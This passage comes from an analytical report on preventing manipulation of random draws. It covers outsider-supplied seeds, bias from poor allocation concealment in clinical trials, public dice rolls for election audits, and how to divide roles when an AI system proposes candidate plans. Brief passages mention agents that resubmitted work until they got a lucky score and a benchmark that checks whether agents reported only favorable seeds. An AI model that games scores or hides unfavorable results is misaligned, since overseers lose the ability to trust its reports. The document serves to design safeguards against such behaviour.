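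Disclosure is unreliable in practice. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier research showing that many experimenters rerandomize without reporting it. Their own model leaves out experimenters who want a particular finding, so it doesn't address what happens when the person counting the draws wants to hide some of them.

AI selection can avoid that problem if an outsider supplies one master seed and a published rule derives ten seeds from it. The program runs all ten and keeps the plan with the highest official score. Anyone can recompute the results and check that the program kept the right plan. The search adds 3.3 bits, so the organization can state its guarantee as 10/q instead of 1/q, and anyone who objects to the extra risk will know its size. The organization can also offset the extra bits by raising q from 0.01 to 0.1.

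Open search early in a study can reduce the benefit of hidden search later. Researchers often adjust results for characteristics such as age, and they can try several sets of characteristics and report the most impressive result. *Rerandomization for covariate balance mitigates p-hacking caused by strategically selecting covariates* (2025) shows that requiring balanced groups at the start reduces the gain from doing this. Removing the gain completely may require a standard of balance too strict to be practical.

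Some tests of AI agents already require this kind of disclosure. *Into the Unknown* (2026) presents a benchmark based on open research problems. For one task in plasma physics, graders check whether the agent reported every random seed or only the favorable ones. After seeing the results, the agent may add finer measurements but may not remove unfavorable ones, and it must disclose any change to its original plan.

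### Concealed allocation in clinical trials

Medicine offers the best evidence on what happens when people with a stake can foresee a random result. In a clinical trial, a random list determines which treatment each patient will receive. Allocation concealment means hiding the next entry from the staff until they have enrolled the patient. If a doctor who believes in a new drug can see that the next patient will get a placebo, the doctor may turn away a patient who seems likely to do well and wait for a sicker one. The list is still random, but the doctor has influenced who gets which treatment.

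Schulz and colleagues found in 1995 that trials with inadequate concealment reported more favorable effects. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) combined seven later studies of the same question. It compared trials of the same treatments with and without clearly adequate concealment, using the ratio of the two groups' odds ratios. A ratio below 1 means the poorly concealed trials made the treatment look better.

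The average ratio was 0.90, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.84 to 0.97. If well-concealed trials show that a drug multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by 0.80, the estimate from the others would typically be about 0.72. The ratio was 0.80 for subjective outcomes such as pain, 1.02 for deaths and 1.03 for other objective outcomes. Page and colleagues therefore found little evidence of bias for objective outcomes.

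*Assessing the risk of bias in randomized controlled trials*, a review of dental research, quotes Wood and colleagues' earlier analysis of 804 trials, which found that poor concealment inflated effects by 17 percent overall, 9 percent for objective outcomes and 31 percent for subjective ones. The largest study that Page and colleagues included draws on the same data, so this analysis doesn't independently confirm their findings.

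Other fields show weaker effects or none. In nutrition trials, *Empirical evidence of study design biases in nutrition randomised controlled trials* found an average ratio of 1.00 across 46 meta-analyses, with an interval of only 0.96 to 1.04. In 198 physical therapy trials, *What is the influence of randomisation sequence generation and allocation concealment* found that poorly concealed trials reported effects 0.12 larger on a standardized scale, but the interval ran from −0.06 to 0.30, so chance could explain the difference.

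The result for deaths makes the cause less certain, because if doctors had regularly steered the sickest patients away from a favored treatment, the effect should have appeared in death rates. Some of the bias in subjective outcomes may therefore come from other faults that poorly concealed trials share, although Page and colleagues used figures adjusted for such faults where they could. But they also had to count trials with unclear reports as poorly concealed, and some of those trials probably concealed the list well, which would make the measured effect too small.

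The trials thus support the argument only moderately. They are a poor guide to the size of the effect in AI selection, because a doctor can turn away only a limited number of patients, while a seed grinder can try thousands of seeds in a second. They do show how easily people neglect the safeguard or fail to report it, since only seven of the 78 trials in the dental review described a correct method of concealment.

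### Public dice in election audits

Election officials face almost the same problem as an organization that draws a plan at random. In a risk-limiting audit, they check a random sample of paper ballots by hand and continue until they have strong evidence that the announced winner really won or have counted every ballot. The officials often belong to a party, and a computer uses a seed to pick the sample.

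Someone who knows the sample in advance can cheat without being caught. Suppose someone alters 1 percent of a county's electronic vote records. A random sample of 200 ballots will include at least one altered record about 87 percent of the time. But if the cheater knows which 200 ballots the auditors will check, they can alter only the records of other ballots, and the audit is certain to miss the changes. *CORLA anonymity of CVR final*, a document on Colorado's audit data, therefore calls for officials to publish a hash of the data before anyone generates the seed.

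Colorado's election rules put the steps in that order. The following timetable comes from the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024).

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 32 days before the election | The secretary of state publishes the risk limit, the largest allowed chance that the audit misses a wrong outcome. |
| 15 days before | Local officials appoint an audit board from voters nominated by the major parties. |
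| Friday after the election | The secretary of state chooses which contests to audit. |
| Day 10 | In most counties, officials upload the list of ballots and the electronic vote records, with a hash of each. |
| Day 13 | Members of the public roll ten-sided dice for a seed of at least 20 digits, and the secretary of state publishes it immediately. |
| Midnight the same day | The secretary of state publishes the list of ballots that the seed selects. |
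| Last business day before officials certify the count | The audit board reports its results. At least two members from different parties must fetch the ballots or watch county staff do so. |

The rule also names the generator and excludes later versions of it, so nobody can get another result by updating the software. If the first sample doesn't give strong enough evidence, the secretary of state keeps it and draws additional ballots, so an unwelcome sample isn't replaced with a new one.

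These protections are weaker because the secretary of state may change any of the requirements by order, and the rule doesn't require the order to come before the dice are rolled. A stricter rule would forbid changes once the counties have uploaded their hashes.

States differ in who rolls the dice for election audits. In Colorado, staff roll only if no members of the public take part (Colorado Secretary of State, *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed*, 2025). In Georgia, twenty people rolled one die each at a public meeting in May 2026 (Homan, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*, 2026). In November 2026, ten Pennsylvania state employees rolled the dice on a livestream (Pennsylvania Department of State, *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election*, 2026). Because they were not outsiders, the public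 had to rely on the dice and the livestream. Texas also livestreamed its dice rolls that month, for the first audit under its new law (Houston Public Media, *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election*, 2026).

Anyone can repeat the steps after the seed is chosen. The Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* gives the seed and names the program that turns it into a list of ballots, so observers can produce the same sample on their own computers.

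None of these accounts compares audits that used public dice with audits that didn't, so they don't show how much cheating the dice prevent. In Georgia's June audit, hand counts of 401 batches agreed with the machines more than 99.99 percent of the time, but a private seed might have given the same result. An open draw can be quick, though. For the July 2026 audit, Boulder County (2026) told the public to expect a meeting of about 15 minutes, including an introduction, and said ballot pulling would start the next day.

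### Who should do what

An organization can copy this arrangement by giving different people the power to finalize the list of candidates, supply the seed, run the draw and order a rerun.

| Role | Who could fill it | What they do | What they must not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the candidates | The team or AI system that proposes the plans, with its verifier | Settle the list, its order, the probabilities, q and the exact software, then publish a hash of everything | Supply the seed, or change anything after the hash is public |
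| Supply the seed | One or more outsiders with no known stake | Give one seed after the hash is public | See the list first, or offer a second seed |
| Run the draw | An operator | Run the program once, then publish the seed, the files and the result | Change a setting or discard a result |
| Order a rerun | Someone outside the other three roles | Apply a rule written before the draw | See the result before deciding |

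The essential division is between control of the candidates and control of the seed, because someone who has both can get any plan on the list selected. The operator needs less independence, since anyone with the published files can repeat the run and expose a false result. This check works only if the program always gives the same output for the same input, which many language models don't. The final pick should therefore come from a simple program that doesn't call a language model.

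An AI system that proposes the plans can also write the selection program, if people check the code and publish its hash before the seed arrives. It should not be able to request another seed, because it could then act like the agents that resubmitted the same work until they got a lucky score.

The rerun rule needs the most care, because a rerun can work as a veto. The rule should list faults that someone can confirm without knowing which plan came up, such as a power failure or a program file that doesn't match its hash. The rerun should use the same seed, so that nobody gains from a false report.

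If the selected plan turns out to be impossible, perhaps because a supplier has gone bankrupt, the operator should take the next number from the same generator. The rule should define "impossible" narrowly enough to exclude plans that are just too expensive. If the organization needs a new seed, it should get one from the same outsiders, publish both results and count them as two tries.
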